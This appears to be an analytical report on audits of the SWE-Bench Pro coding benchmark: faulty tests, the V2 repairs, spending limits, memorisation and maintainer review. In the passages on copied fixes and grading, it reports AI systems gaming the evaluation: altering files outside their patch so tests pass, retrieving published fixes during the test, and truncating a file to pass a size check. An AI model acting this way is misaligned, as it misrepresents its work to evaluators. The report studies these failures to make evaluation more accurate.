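OpenAI's July 2026 audit covered far more tasks. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently.

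The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. The engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises this as about 30% and sorts the problems into four kinds:

- The tests insist on details of the solution that the description doesn't mention.
- The description leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and that a developer couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
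- The description is misleading or contradicts the tests.

The third kind leads to false acceptances and the others mainly to false rejections. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

The engineers formed their opinions before seeing the automated analysis, so their agreement with it is more informative. But they reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks. The other 445 may contain faults that the filter missed, so the true share of tasks that are faulty by the engineers' standard could be higher than 34.1%.

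After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Apart from its commercial interest, OpenAI has a practical reason to want accurate tests, because its evaluations inform decisions about safety and when to release a model.

### Models can solve "broken" tasks

OpenAI reports that the top score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Subtracting the broken tasks from 100% doesn't give the highest possible score. With 27.4% of tasks broken, the result would be 72.6%, which is 7.7 points below the top score.

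A score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents listed 200 tasks as broken, so even if the model solved all 531 others, it must also have solved at least 56 of the broken ones. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, so by their count the model must have solved at least 105 of them, or 14.4 points of its score.

Tests that check too little can explain only some of this. The agents named them as the main problem in about 30 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 26 tasks with some other main problem, such as an unfair test or an unclear description.

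As with the flawed tasks in Verified, the model may have guessed or memorized the details that the tests expect. It may also have found the published fix, and in a few cases the reviewers may have been wrong about the task. OpenAI calls a task broken if its result is unreliable, so broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

### How Scale and Reflection AI repaired the tasks

Scale and Reflection AI describe their repair in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. An early automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised those. Two further audits then flagged 200 tasks. (OpenAI's agents also arrived at 200, but by a different process, so the two lists needn't match.)

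In the first of these two audits, a language model compared each task's description with its tests and gold patch, and a person reviewed the flags. In the second, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task with two scaffolds. Another language model then examined the failures and judged whether the system or the task was at fault. The second audit found 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed.

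The 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking the language models' flags and rejected them on 45 tasks. More than half of the rejected flags were for descriptions that supposedly gave away the solution.

The engineers' rule was that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the gold patch adds, the description must state that behaviour, but not how the gold patch implements it. They generally left the tests unchanged, and they discarded any task whose tests were wrong. When they changed a description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The change went into V2 only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

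This is a good check that a description is sufficient, much better than asking whether it looks clear. But it can't prove that every correct solution will pass, because the second engineer wrote only one.

Scale and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 tasks in all, which left a final set of 642:

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description doesn't state | False rejection | 119 | 22 |
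| The description contradicts the tests | False rejection | 10 | 5 |
| The description gives away the solution | Makes the task easier | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little | False acceptance | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | Mostly false rejection | 228 | 19 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

One task with an unstated requirement comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. If Vuls can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder instead. Two of the systems did this and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test requires `Sample`, because the gold patch removes `.app`, but that step isn't in the task description. After the engineers added it to the description, all five systems in a later comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

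A task from Flipt, a tool that lets developers turn software features on and off, shows the opposite error. The task is to add a cache, which stores data so the program can fetch it quickly. The tests only check what happens when something goes wrong, so a system could pass with a storage function that does nothing and a lookup function that never finds anything. The engineers discarded the task because fixing it would have required new tests, which they generally didn't write.

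Another Flipt task had sound tests but faulty grading software. Any correct solution has to update a sample settings file, and the hidden tests come with their own changes to the same file. The old grader couldn't apply those changes on top of the system's version, so it gave a score of zero. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to errors like this. V2 restores the original file before it adds the tests, and the patch that scored zero now passes.

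V2 also drops the instruction not to edit tests, because the grader now resets the test files itself. Shi complained that the old prompt stopped models from testing their work, and figures in VentureBeat support this. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in over 80% of their DeepSWE attempts, but in only 28% and 18% of their SWE-Bench Pro attempts, respectively.

### Was two thirds of the benchmark broken?

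The 480 tasks make up 66% of the public set, more than twice OpenAI's 30%. The two figures measure different things, because Scale and Reflection AI counted every task for which they changed at least one file.

For 223 of the 480, they changed only the grading files. Many of these edits made the grader run only the tests that count towards the result, instead of every test in the project. This sometimes prevented real errors, since a long test run could run out of memory or time. In other cases, the old setup may have produced the right grade anyway.

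Without these 223 tasks, the count falls to 257, or 35%. That is close to the figure from OpenAI's engineers, but partly by coincidence. The 257 include 15 tasks that Scale and Reflection AI reworded without correcting a defect, and six discarded tasks for which no reported problem had held up. The count also leaves out any grading-file changes that corrected a real mistake.

Both audits still point to a substantial problem, and Scale had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own benchmark, though it did have an interest in presenting the repaired version as trustworthy. Jeff Da, a lead author of V2, also helped create the original, and VentureBeat notes that Scale sells evaluation services to companies whose models it ranks.

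The choice of models may also have affected which faults were found. The audit of failed attempts could detect an unfair test only if Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 wrote a reasonable solution that failed it. If Google's Gemini tends to solve a problem differently, the audit could have missed a test that rejects its approach.

### Incomplete solutions that still pass

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described false acceptances the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and reported that the tests often barely checked the requested feature. One task is to add a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

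*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases systematically. For each patch that had passed a benchmark's tests, a language model listed the requirements in the task description and searched for any that the patch might violate. It wrote a new test for each suspected violation and kept the test only if the gold patch passed it. If the original patch failed a remaining test, another model checked whether the description really asked for the behaviour it tested. The patch counted as *refuted* only if the second model confirmed this.

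Some requirements are only implied. If most of the models whose patches passed had ignored such a requirement, Yao and colleagues attributed the failure to the description and did not count it against the patch.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share of passing attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (original) | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 15.0% |
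| DeepSWE 1.0 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 19.9% |

The high rate for DeepSWE is surprising, since Datacurve wrote its tests to check what a program does. One task involves making compressed copies of data. The tests check that a copy is small enough, but not that anyone can open it. One model passed by cutting the end off the file, which made it unreadable.

The last column can be compared with Datacurve's figures, which are also shares of all attempts. For SWE-Bench Pro, Yao and colleagues' 15.0% is nearly twice Datacurve's 8.5%. The two audits differ far more on DeepSWE, where Datacurve found 0.3% and Yao and colleagues found 19.9%.

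Different models and samples can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A stricter standard probably accounts for much of it. Yao and colleagues considered a patch refuted if they found a single violated requirement. An engineer reviewing the same patch might approve it with a request to handle one more unusual case. Longer descriptions also contain more requirements to violate, which would help explain why SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE did worse than SWE-bench Verified.

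Yao and colleagues have the stronger evidence for individual errors, because each comes with a test that others can run. Their overall rates are less certain, because language models decided which requirements mattered. Even so, 0.3% looks far too optimistic, and hand-written tests don't guarantee that DeepSWE grades correctly.

The 29.2% for SWE-Bench Pro applies only to the original tasks, but there is reason to suspect that V2 still accepts some incomplete patches. Scale and Reflection AI discarded 33 tasks because their tests checked too little, and they strengthened the tests of one more. But OpenAI's engineers had considered weak tests the main problem in about 69 tasks. V2's audit of failed attempts, like OpenAI's audit of Verified, was not designed to find incomplete patches that pass.

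*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that every gold patch passes and that submitting no changes always fails. Those checks are necessary, but they don't cover wrong solutions that change the code, as most do. Rerunning the Yao audit on V2 would give a better idea of how many of these pass.

Sometimes the gold patch is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another Flipt task, in which the developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so "is not one of" should be true, but the test passes only if the result is false. A system that correctly implements the feature therefore fails. Running the test on the gold patch can't reveal the error, because the patch contains the same mistake and passes.

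### Can language models find unfair tests?

Expert audits are expensive, and every new benchmark needs one. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) tested whether language models could do part of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were given each task's description and tests, but not the project's code or the gold patch. Each model had to imagine competent developers writing correct solutions from the description, and predict whether all of them would pass the tests. A task counted as unfair only if both models predicted that some would fail.

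Aggarwal and Hu measured the two models' accuracy on tasks that people had already clearly judged fair or unfair. The models correctly flagged 100 of 112 tasks with unfair tests (89%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 fair ones (4%). On SWE-Bench Pro, they caught only 35 of 45 unfair tasks (78%). Accuracy may be lower on borderline tasks, because the tasks Aggarwal and Hu used were mostly clear-cut.

Applied to whole benchmarks, the method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The second figure is higher than the roughly 21% for which Scale and Reflection AI recorded an unstated requirement or a contradiction. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task if its tests would fail a reasonable alternative, even if most developers would make the choice that the tests expect. They also had no set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fair, so nobody knows how often the models flag fair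 tasks there.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code, though only for SWE-bench Verified. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed the new-behaviour tests on flagged tasks without breaking anything else. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the task description didn't support, and 61% of the patches then passed.

Looser tests pass more patches even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers included a comparison. When they forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. When loosening was optional, the model changed none of those tests. The difference supports the flags, but the model that rewrote the tests was also one of the two judges, so the check was not fully independent.

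Adding the newly passing patches would raise the top 30 systems' scores on Verified by up to 12 points. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper limit, because some of these patches may be wrong in the part that the new tests no longer check. Loosening unfair tests carries this risk. V2 avoids it by adding the missing detail to the description instead, but this tells the system more about the expected solution.

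### Correct patches that a model copied

A correct patch can still be misleading if the model copied it from an existing fix. The tests correctly accept the copy, so the formula for grading errors doesn't account for this problem. It often makes sense for an engineer to use an existing fix, but a copied fix is little evidence of whether the model could repair a bug that nobody has solved yet.

In one check during the work on V2, a leading model had copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Scale and Reflection AI blocked its access to GitHub, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 correspond to 15.6 percentage points on the full public set. Copying was a serious problem, but discarding all 351 results would have been a mistake, since the model could solve about two thirds of those tasks without looking up the answer during the test.

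*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also describes a separate repair project called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. When that project's researchers blocked access to leaked answers, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Those 15 are probably ordinary variation between runs, which is much too small to explain the 186.

Retrieval can also distort model rankings, because some models do it far more than others. VentureBeat reports that copied fixes accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in Datacurve's SWE-Bench Pro sample. Datacurve found no such cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and found them in around 1% of Gemini's attempts.

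V2 removes the later project history and lets a system connect only to the model that runs it. It also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. The original grader reused the environment the system had worked in, and a few systems had altered files outside their patch in ways that made the tests pass. The fresh copy leaves out those changes, but it would still include a fake component inside the patch, so Scale and Reflection AI audit the patches for that separately.

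None of this prevents a model from reproducing a memorized answer. V2 still uses public projects, and their fixes are older than the models that Scale and Reflection AI tested.

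## How large was the gap, what was it made of, and where does it stand?

In September 2025, leading models solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified but about 23% of SWE-Bench Pro's public set, a gap of nearly 50 percentage points. Between a third and a half of that gap came from Scale's limits on how much each model could spend and how many steps it could take. Most of the rest probably comes from harder tasks and unfair tests, and a smaller part from memorization of Verified.

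The gap has since closed. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version, compared with 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Which scores can be compared?

| Date | Model | Tasks | Score | Scaffold and limits | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Leading models | Verified | Over 70% | Various | Various |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Pro, public set | 23.3% | SWE-agent, $2 and 50 turns per task | Scale |
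| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Pro, public set | 17.6% | SWE-agent, $2 and 50 turns per task | Scale |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Pro, public set | 42.7% | SWE-agent, no cost cap, 250 turns | Scale |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro, public set | 43.6% | SWE-agent, no cost cap, 250 turns | Scale |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Pro, public set | 59.1% | mini-swe-agent | Scale |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Pro, public set | 80.3% | Anthropic's own scaffold | Anthropic |
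| October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Pro, public set | 61.5% | mini-swe-agent | Scale |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Pro, set not stated | 89.9% | Scaffold not stated, average of five attempts | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Pro V2 | 99.4% | Claude Code, 50 minutes, no web access | Scale and Reflection AI |

In its July audit, OpenAI gave 80.3% as the top score on the public set. Morph (2026), a coding tools company, attributes that score to Claude Fable 5. The 89.9% figure is from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, as recorded by LLM Reference (2026).

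Most of these rows can't be compared directly. Under the new limits, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%, less than a point above the older Sonnet 4's 42.7%. GPT-5 scored 23.3% two months earlier under the old limits, so the 20-point difference between it and Sonnet 4.5 isn't evidence of a great advance.

The scaffold also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the public leaderboard that Deng and colleagues set up, and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to Quesma's (2026) chart of mostly self-reported scores. Developers choose settings that suit their own models, but that doesn't make their scores wrong. CAIS, for example, reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results using Codex.

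Even Scale AI's own leaderboard mixes different settings. Some runs stopped after 50 turns and others after 250, which may be why GPT-5.2 scored lower (29.9%) than the older GPT-5 (41.8%). Scale also removed some unit tests in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not based on exactly the same tests.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the top score on this board, 61.5%, but that is a poor estimate of what the best models of October 2026 can score, because Scale's boards have no entries for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The V2 score is for a leading model, but its tasks, instructions and grading software all differ from those used for the earlier scores.

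### What changed when Scale lifted the limits?

A *turn* is one round in which the model issues a command and sees the result. The first version of the SWE-Bench Pro paper gives a maximum of 200 turns. In a note of October 3, 2025, however, Deng and colleagues explained that the runs had stopped at 50 turns or $2 per task, and that this had limited the models' performance. They then ran new tests with no cost cap and up to 250 turns:

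| Model | $2 and 50 turns | No cost cap, 250 turns | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.9 |

The scaffold and the tasks stayed the same, but the limits on cost and turns changed together, so it's impossible to tell which mattered more. The increase for GPT-5 is also uncertain by several points, because Scale first published a score of 36.3% for it under the new limits and warned that these initial results might change.

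The limits changed the ranking too. GPT-5 was 8.3 points ahead of Sonnet 4 with the limits and 0.9 points behind without them. A dollar cap disadvantages models that cost more for the same amount of text, and a turn cap disadvantages models that work in many small steps.

Deng and colleagues' analysis of the failed runs is consistent with this. They had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and choose a cause from a list. No patch was submitted in 63% of GPT-5's failures and 58% of Sonnet 4's. The possible causes for those runs were trouble with tools, too much text for the model's context window, and getting stuck in a loop. The list did not include running out of money or turns, so GPT-5 had to give such runs a different label.

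However, that analysis covers 724 failed GPT-5 runs, although a model that solves 23.3% of 731 tasks fails only about 561. It presumably includes other runs, which may have had different settings.

Costs from 2026 also suggest that the $2 cap was tight. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, each task cost an average of $2.90 with Claude Code, $2.30 with GPT-6 Astra and $3 with Gemini. Prices and models have changed since 2025, but a $2 cap would have stopped many of these runs early.

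With the OpenHands scaffold, Sonnet 4 scored 70.4% on Verified and GPT-5 scored 71.8%. Sonnet 4's gap between Verified and Pro was therefore 52.8 points with the limits and 27.7 without them, so the limits account for 48% of its original gap. GPT-5's gap was 45.9 points with the limits and 30.0 without them, so the limits account for 35%.

These shares are approximate because the Verified scores come from a different scaffold. The effect of the limits also depends on the size of the tasks. A two-line fix rarely needs 50 turns, so the same cap would probably have lowered scores far less on Verified. Part of the apparent effect of the limits therefore comes from the tasks being too large to finish within them.

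### How much lower are scores on larger tasks?

Deng and colleagues report that resolve rates fall considerably as the gold patch gets longer and touches more files. The trend is clearer for small and medium-sized patches than for the largest. Only 20 to 30 public tasks change more than 500 lines, and about as many change more than ten files. With 25 tasks, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

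Models also score lower on Verified tasks that need larger patches. In Vals AI's test, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% of all Verified tasks, but only 40% of the 42 tasks that reviewers expected to take one to four hours. It scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro's public set. If Pro's tasks are about as demanding as the longer ones in Verified, difficulty alone could explain why Opus 4.5 scored about 30 points lower on Pro.

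That comparison is rough. With 42 tasks, the 40% could be off by 15 points either way, and Pro's tasks come with lists of requirements that Verified's don't have. But it shows that a large gap can appear without any difference in contamination, because the longer Verified tasks are just as public as the short ones.

Scores also depend on the programming language. Verified is entirely in Python, and some models scored above 30% on Pro's Python and Go tasks even in the original tests. Results in JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost zero to over 30%. The differences between projects were larger still. On some projects no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved over half. An average over 11 projects therefore depends a good deal on which ones Scale chose.

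### Do models do worse on private code?

Every model with published scores for both the public and the commercial set did worse on the commercial one:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025* | | | |
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
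| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| *2026* | | | |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The 2025 scores come from the first version of the paper, which describes one setup for both sets. The 2026 scores come from Scale's two leaderboards, as reported by Morph, and comparing them assumes that Scale used the same limits on both.

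The revised paper's main table has new public scores from runs without the cost cap, but the paper's commercial scores are almost unchanged from the first version, so they probably come from the capped runs. About three quarters of the 33.6-point difference between Sonnet 4's public score (42.7%) and its commercial score (9.1%) is due to the limits, not to the code being private. With the cap applied to both sets, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 25.9% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial one.

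The commercial set has only 276 tasks, so the difference between a model's scores on the two sets is uncertain by five to seven points for most of these models. The drops for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 could be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's drop of 15.7 points is too large to be.

Familiarity with public projects, harder private code, or unfair tests in the commercial set could explain the drops. Retrieval could also widen the gap, because a model can find a public project's fix on GitHub but not a startup's private fix.

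GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set but trails it by 3.7 points on the commercial set. Harder code alone would probably lower both models' scores by similar amounts. GPT-5.4 may know the public projects better. It is less likely to have retrieved the fixes, since Datacurve found no copied fixes in its runs. The two sets also contain different projects, which may suit one model more than the other. GPT-5.4's drop is 10.9 points larger, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference could still be mostly chance.

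### How much of the gap could be memory?

Chen and colleagues tested one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, on disguised code. It solved 46.8% of Verified, 35.6% after they removed familiar names and other cues, and 17.27% of 110 tasks newer than the model. Removing the cues accounts for 11.2 points of the 29.5-point total drop, or 38%, though some of that may be because unfamiliar names make code harder to follow.

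The other 18.3 points could have several causes:

- The new tasks may be harder. GPT-5.4-mini needed 15.8 actions per task on them, compared with 11.3 on Verified.
- The new tasks, which come from SWE-rebench, had no human review like Verified's, so more of them may be unclear or unfair.
- The new tasks come from other projects, which the model may know less well.
- The model may have deeper memories that new names don't remove. Someone who remembers how Django fixed the `get_FOO_display` bug could recognise it from a reworded description and recall that the fix is to check whether the user has already written that method. The model would still have to find the code, but it would know what to do there.
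- Chance plays a part as well. With 110 tasks, the 95% range for the last score is about 11% to 25%.

The experiment can't separate these causes, so memory's share of the 29.5 points could be well below 38% or well above it.

The breakdown also describes a different gap, because the new tasks are not from SWE-Bench Pro. According to Quesma's chart, OpenAI reported 54.4% for GPT-5.4-mini on Pro, far above its 17% on the new tasks and also above the 46.8% that Chen and colleagues measured on Verified. Pro is the harder test, so OpenAI must have used very different settings. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the model stopped after about 11 actions on average, although it could have taken 250.

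Sonnet 4 is a better example for the gap between Verified and Pro, because Wu and colleagues' clean tasks give an estimate of how much memory added to its Verified score. The estimate is 8.3 points, or 5.3 after adjusting for task length.

| Part of Sonnet 4's gap | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and turn limits | 25.1 | 48% |
| Fixes that were probably in the training data | 5.3–8.3 | 10–16% |
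| Everything else | 19.4–22.4 | 37–42% |
| Total: 70.4% on Verified minus 17.6% on Pro | 52.8 | 100% |

"Everything else" includes larger tasks, more languages, unfair tests and the different scaffolds. It may also include memory that Wu and colleagues' method misses, such as recall of discussions about a fix or general knowledge of a project like Django. But the calculation assumes that memory didn't help Sonnet 4 on Pro. If it did, memory would explain less of the difference between the two scores.

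Even if memory were worth twice as much as the higher estimate, it would account for less than a third of the original gap.

### Leaked answers or harder tasks?

Some people have taken the gap as evidence that Verified scores were largely due to leaked answers. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use it to argue that benchmark scores don't show progress toward artificial general intelligence, which they consider mathematically impossible. They accept that some of the gap reflects harder tasks, but conclude that the Verified score was "to a material degree, a measure of training configuration" and of quirks in the test's software.

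They wrongly attribute the 23% to private code that Scale obtained commercially. It comes from the public set, whose fixes are on GitHub. It is a score on a different set of public tasks, which models had probably seen less often. The best score on private code at the time was 17.8%.

Scale AI also emphasised unseen code, calling the lower scores on the commercial set a "more realistic measure of generalization". But it attributed the drop from Verified to Pro's public set to the new tasks being harder and more realistic. Deng and colleagues likewise saw a "critical gap between current agent capabilities and the demands of real-world development".

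The later results fit the second explanation better. Sonnet 4's score more than doubled on the same tasks within weeks, and leaked answers can't explain that because the model and its training hadn't changed. By October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 had solved just over half of the commercial tasks, where scores should have stayed low if models could solve little beyond what they had memorised. More generous limits probably explain part of the rise in commercial scores, and AI companies may have seen some of the code during earlier tests, but neither seems likely to account for all of it.

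The results also weaken the claim that the gap reflected the demands of real development. A company that needs a change across four files, which might take an engineer several hours, would have little reason to stop the model once the run has cost $2.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that contamination can rarely be ruled out is better supported. Some of the Verified scores did come from memorization, and a test on familiar public projects will tend to overstate how well a model handles private ones. But the 50-point gap does not measure the size of either effect.

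### From 80.3% to 99.4%

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested 11 systems on the repaired tasks and on a "Hard split" of 51 tasks. Each task had a 50-minute time limit.

| Model | Scaffold | V2 (642 tasks) | 95% range | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 96.0–98.5% | 88.2% |
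| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 93.8–97.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 93.6–96.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 90.1–94.2% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 87.3–92.0% | 56.9% |
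| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed only four tasks, and each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one of the leading systems. Those systems have nearly saturated the test, but it still separates weaker models.

The rise from 80.3% has several causes. V2 dropped 89 of the original 731 tasks, of which the model behind the 80.3% had solved about 587. Even if it had failed all 89 dropped tasks, its score on the remaining 642 would be 91.4%. At least 8 of the 19 points must therefore have other causes, such as the repairs, better models or different settings.

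The repairs helped. Of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every system tested on the old version, including Opus 5. After the repair, all the leading systems solved 15 of them, which is worth 2.3 points on V2. The total number of points the repairs added is unknown because nobody has published a controlled comparison of one system on the old and new versions of the whole set.

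The choice of scaffold made little difference to most scores. Scale and Reflection AI ran three open-weight models with three scaffolds each. GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's varied by 7.5. Models that solve over 95% of tasks have little room to vary, so the choice of scaffold may matter more on a harder test.

The time limit also had only a small effect. Gemini reached it on 78 tasks, but 65 of its unfinished patches passed anyway. More time could have added at most 13 tasks, or 2 points.

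### How hard is the Hard split?

The Hard split shows differences between models that score similarly on the full set. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 51 hard tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 30, though they did about equally well on the other 591. With so few hard tasks, the ranking of the top four remains unclear.

Scale and Reflection AI chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and removed three of the 54 candidates after an expert review. They then edited the instructions for 39 of the remaining 51. Some tasks may have been difficult mainly because their instructions were incomplete, and the edits may have made them easier. That could help explain how Opus 5 solved 50 of the 51. Other tasks are still hard for the weaker models, which solved only a little over half.

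### Could memory explain the 99.4%?

V2 blocks retrieval, but retrieval probably isn't why Opus 5 did so well before the block. In 642 runs with an open network, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Even if it had copied the fix in all 25 runs, that would have added less than 4 points to its score.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges that memory is harder to exclude, because the public fixes are older than the models. A model could pass by remembering a fix, and the network, the project history and the grader would show no sign of it.

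There is some reason to suspect contamination. In the E2E-SWE test, Claude Fable 5 reproduced long stretches of existing public programs almost word for word. Models from several companies score above 95%, but that is weak evidence against contamination because they have probably all been trained on the same public code.

The 18 tasks that every system had failed before the repairs are evidence against memorisation. In the Vuls task, for instance, a model that remembered the gold patch would have known to remove `.app` from the application's name, even though the instructions didn't mention it. Opus 5 failed these tasks too, so it had evidently not memorised their fixes well enough to pass. But they are a small group in which failures are over-represented, so they can't show how many of the other fixes it remembered.

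Scores on private tasks would help settle the question, but by October 2026 none of the top five models on V2 appeared on Scale's commercial leaderboard. The highest score there was still 51.5%.

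## What do the scores say about the distance to autonomous engineering?

A high score on SWE-bench or its successors shows that an AI system can carry out a well-described change so that the tests pass. An autonomous engineer would also have to turn a request into software that other people are willing to use and maintain, without anyone correcting its work along the way. Project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and would have merged only about half of them, even after an adjustment for how often they reject human work.

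Low scores are no better as a guide, because they can rise very quickly.

### Does a low score mean that autonomy is far off?

Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro from tasks that may take a professional engineer "hours to days". They inferred a "critical gap" from the first scores of about 23%. Apart from the effect of the spending and turn limits, that reasonably described the situation in September 2025. It would have been a badly wrong forecast, because the top score passed 80% by the following June.

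Scores can rise this fast because a task counts as solved only if every part of it works. Suppose a task needs changes to four files, about the average for SWE-Bench Pro, and a model gets each change right 70% of the time. If the changes succeed or fail independently, the model solves only 24% of such tasks, even though it gets most of the changes right. At 95% per change, it solves 81%.

Something similar happened with FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal with tasks such as optimising compilers. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents ran for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all the tasks. A later announcement, reposted by Backlist, says Claude Fable 5 worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks and saturated some of them.

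Low scores won't all necessarily rise soon, and ability may not rise as fast as the scores do. Landgrebe and Smith invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. An AI company can train its models on tasks that resemble SWE-Bench Pro's and improve them more on the benchmark than on the work its customers need. The rise from 23% shows that agents can improve on these tasks, but how much closer it brought autonomous engineering depends on what a passing patch is worth.

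### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

SWE-bench uses a script in place of the maintainer who would normally review a pull request. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much difference that makes.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, in private copies of the projects as they were before each fix.

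METR mixed in 47 gold patches and did not tell the reviewers which patches came from AI. Two of its decisions favoured the agents. It asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files.

In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed SWE-bench's tests. To check this, METR also had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected solution for only one task.

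The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR accepted only 68% of the gold patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides the maintainers' acceptance rates for models by 0.68, so that a model whose patches are accepted as often as the human-written ones scores 100%.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and maintainers would merge 17 of those patches. The raw gap is 33 points. Dividing the 17% merge rate by 0.68 gives an adjusted rate of 25%, which is half the pass rate and reduces the gap to 25 points.

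These invented numbers are close to the real result. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error figures don't include this uncertainty. In the example above, a baseline of 55% would still leave a gap of 19 points, and one of 81% would increase the gap to 29.

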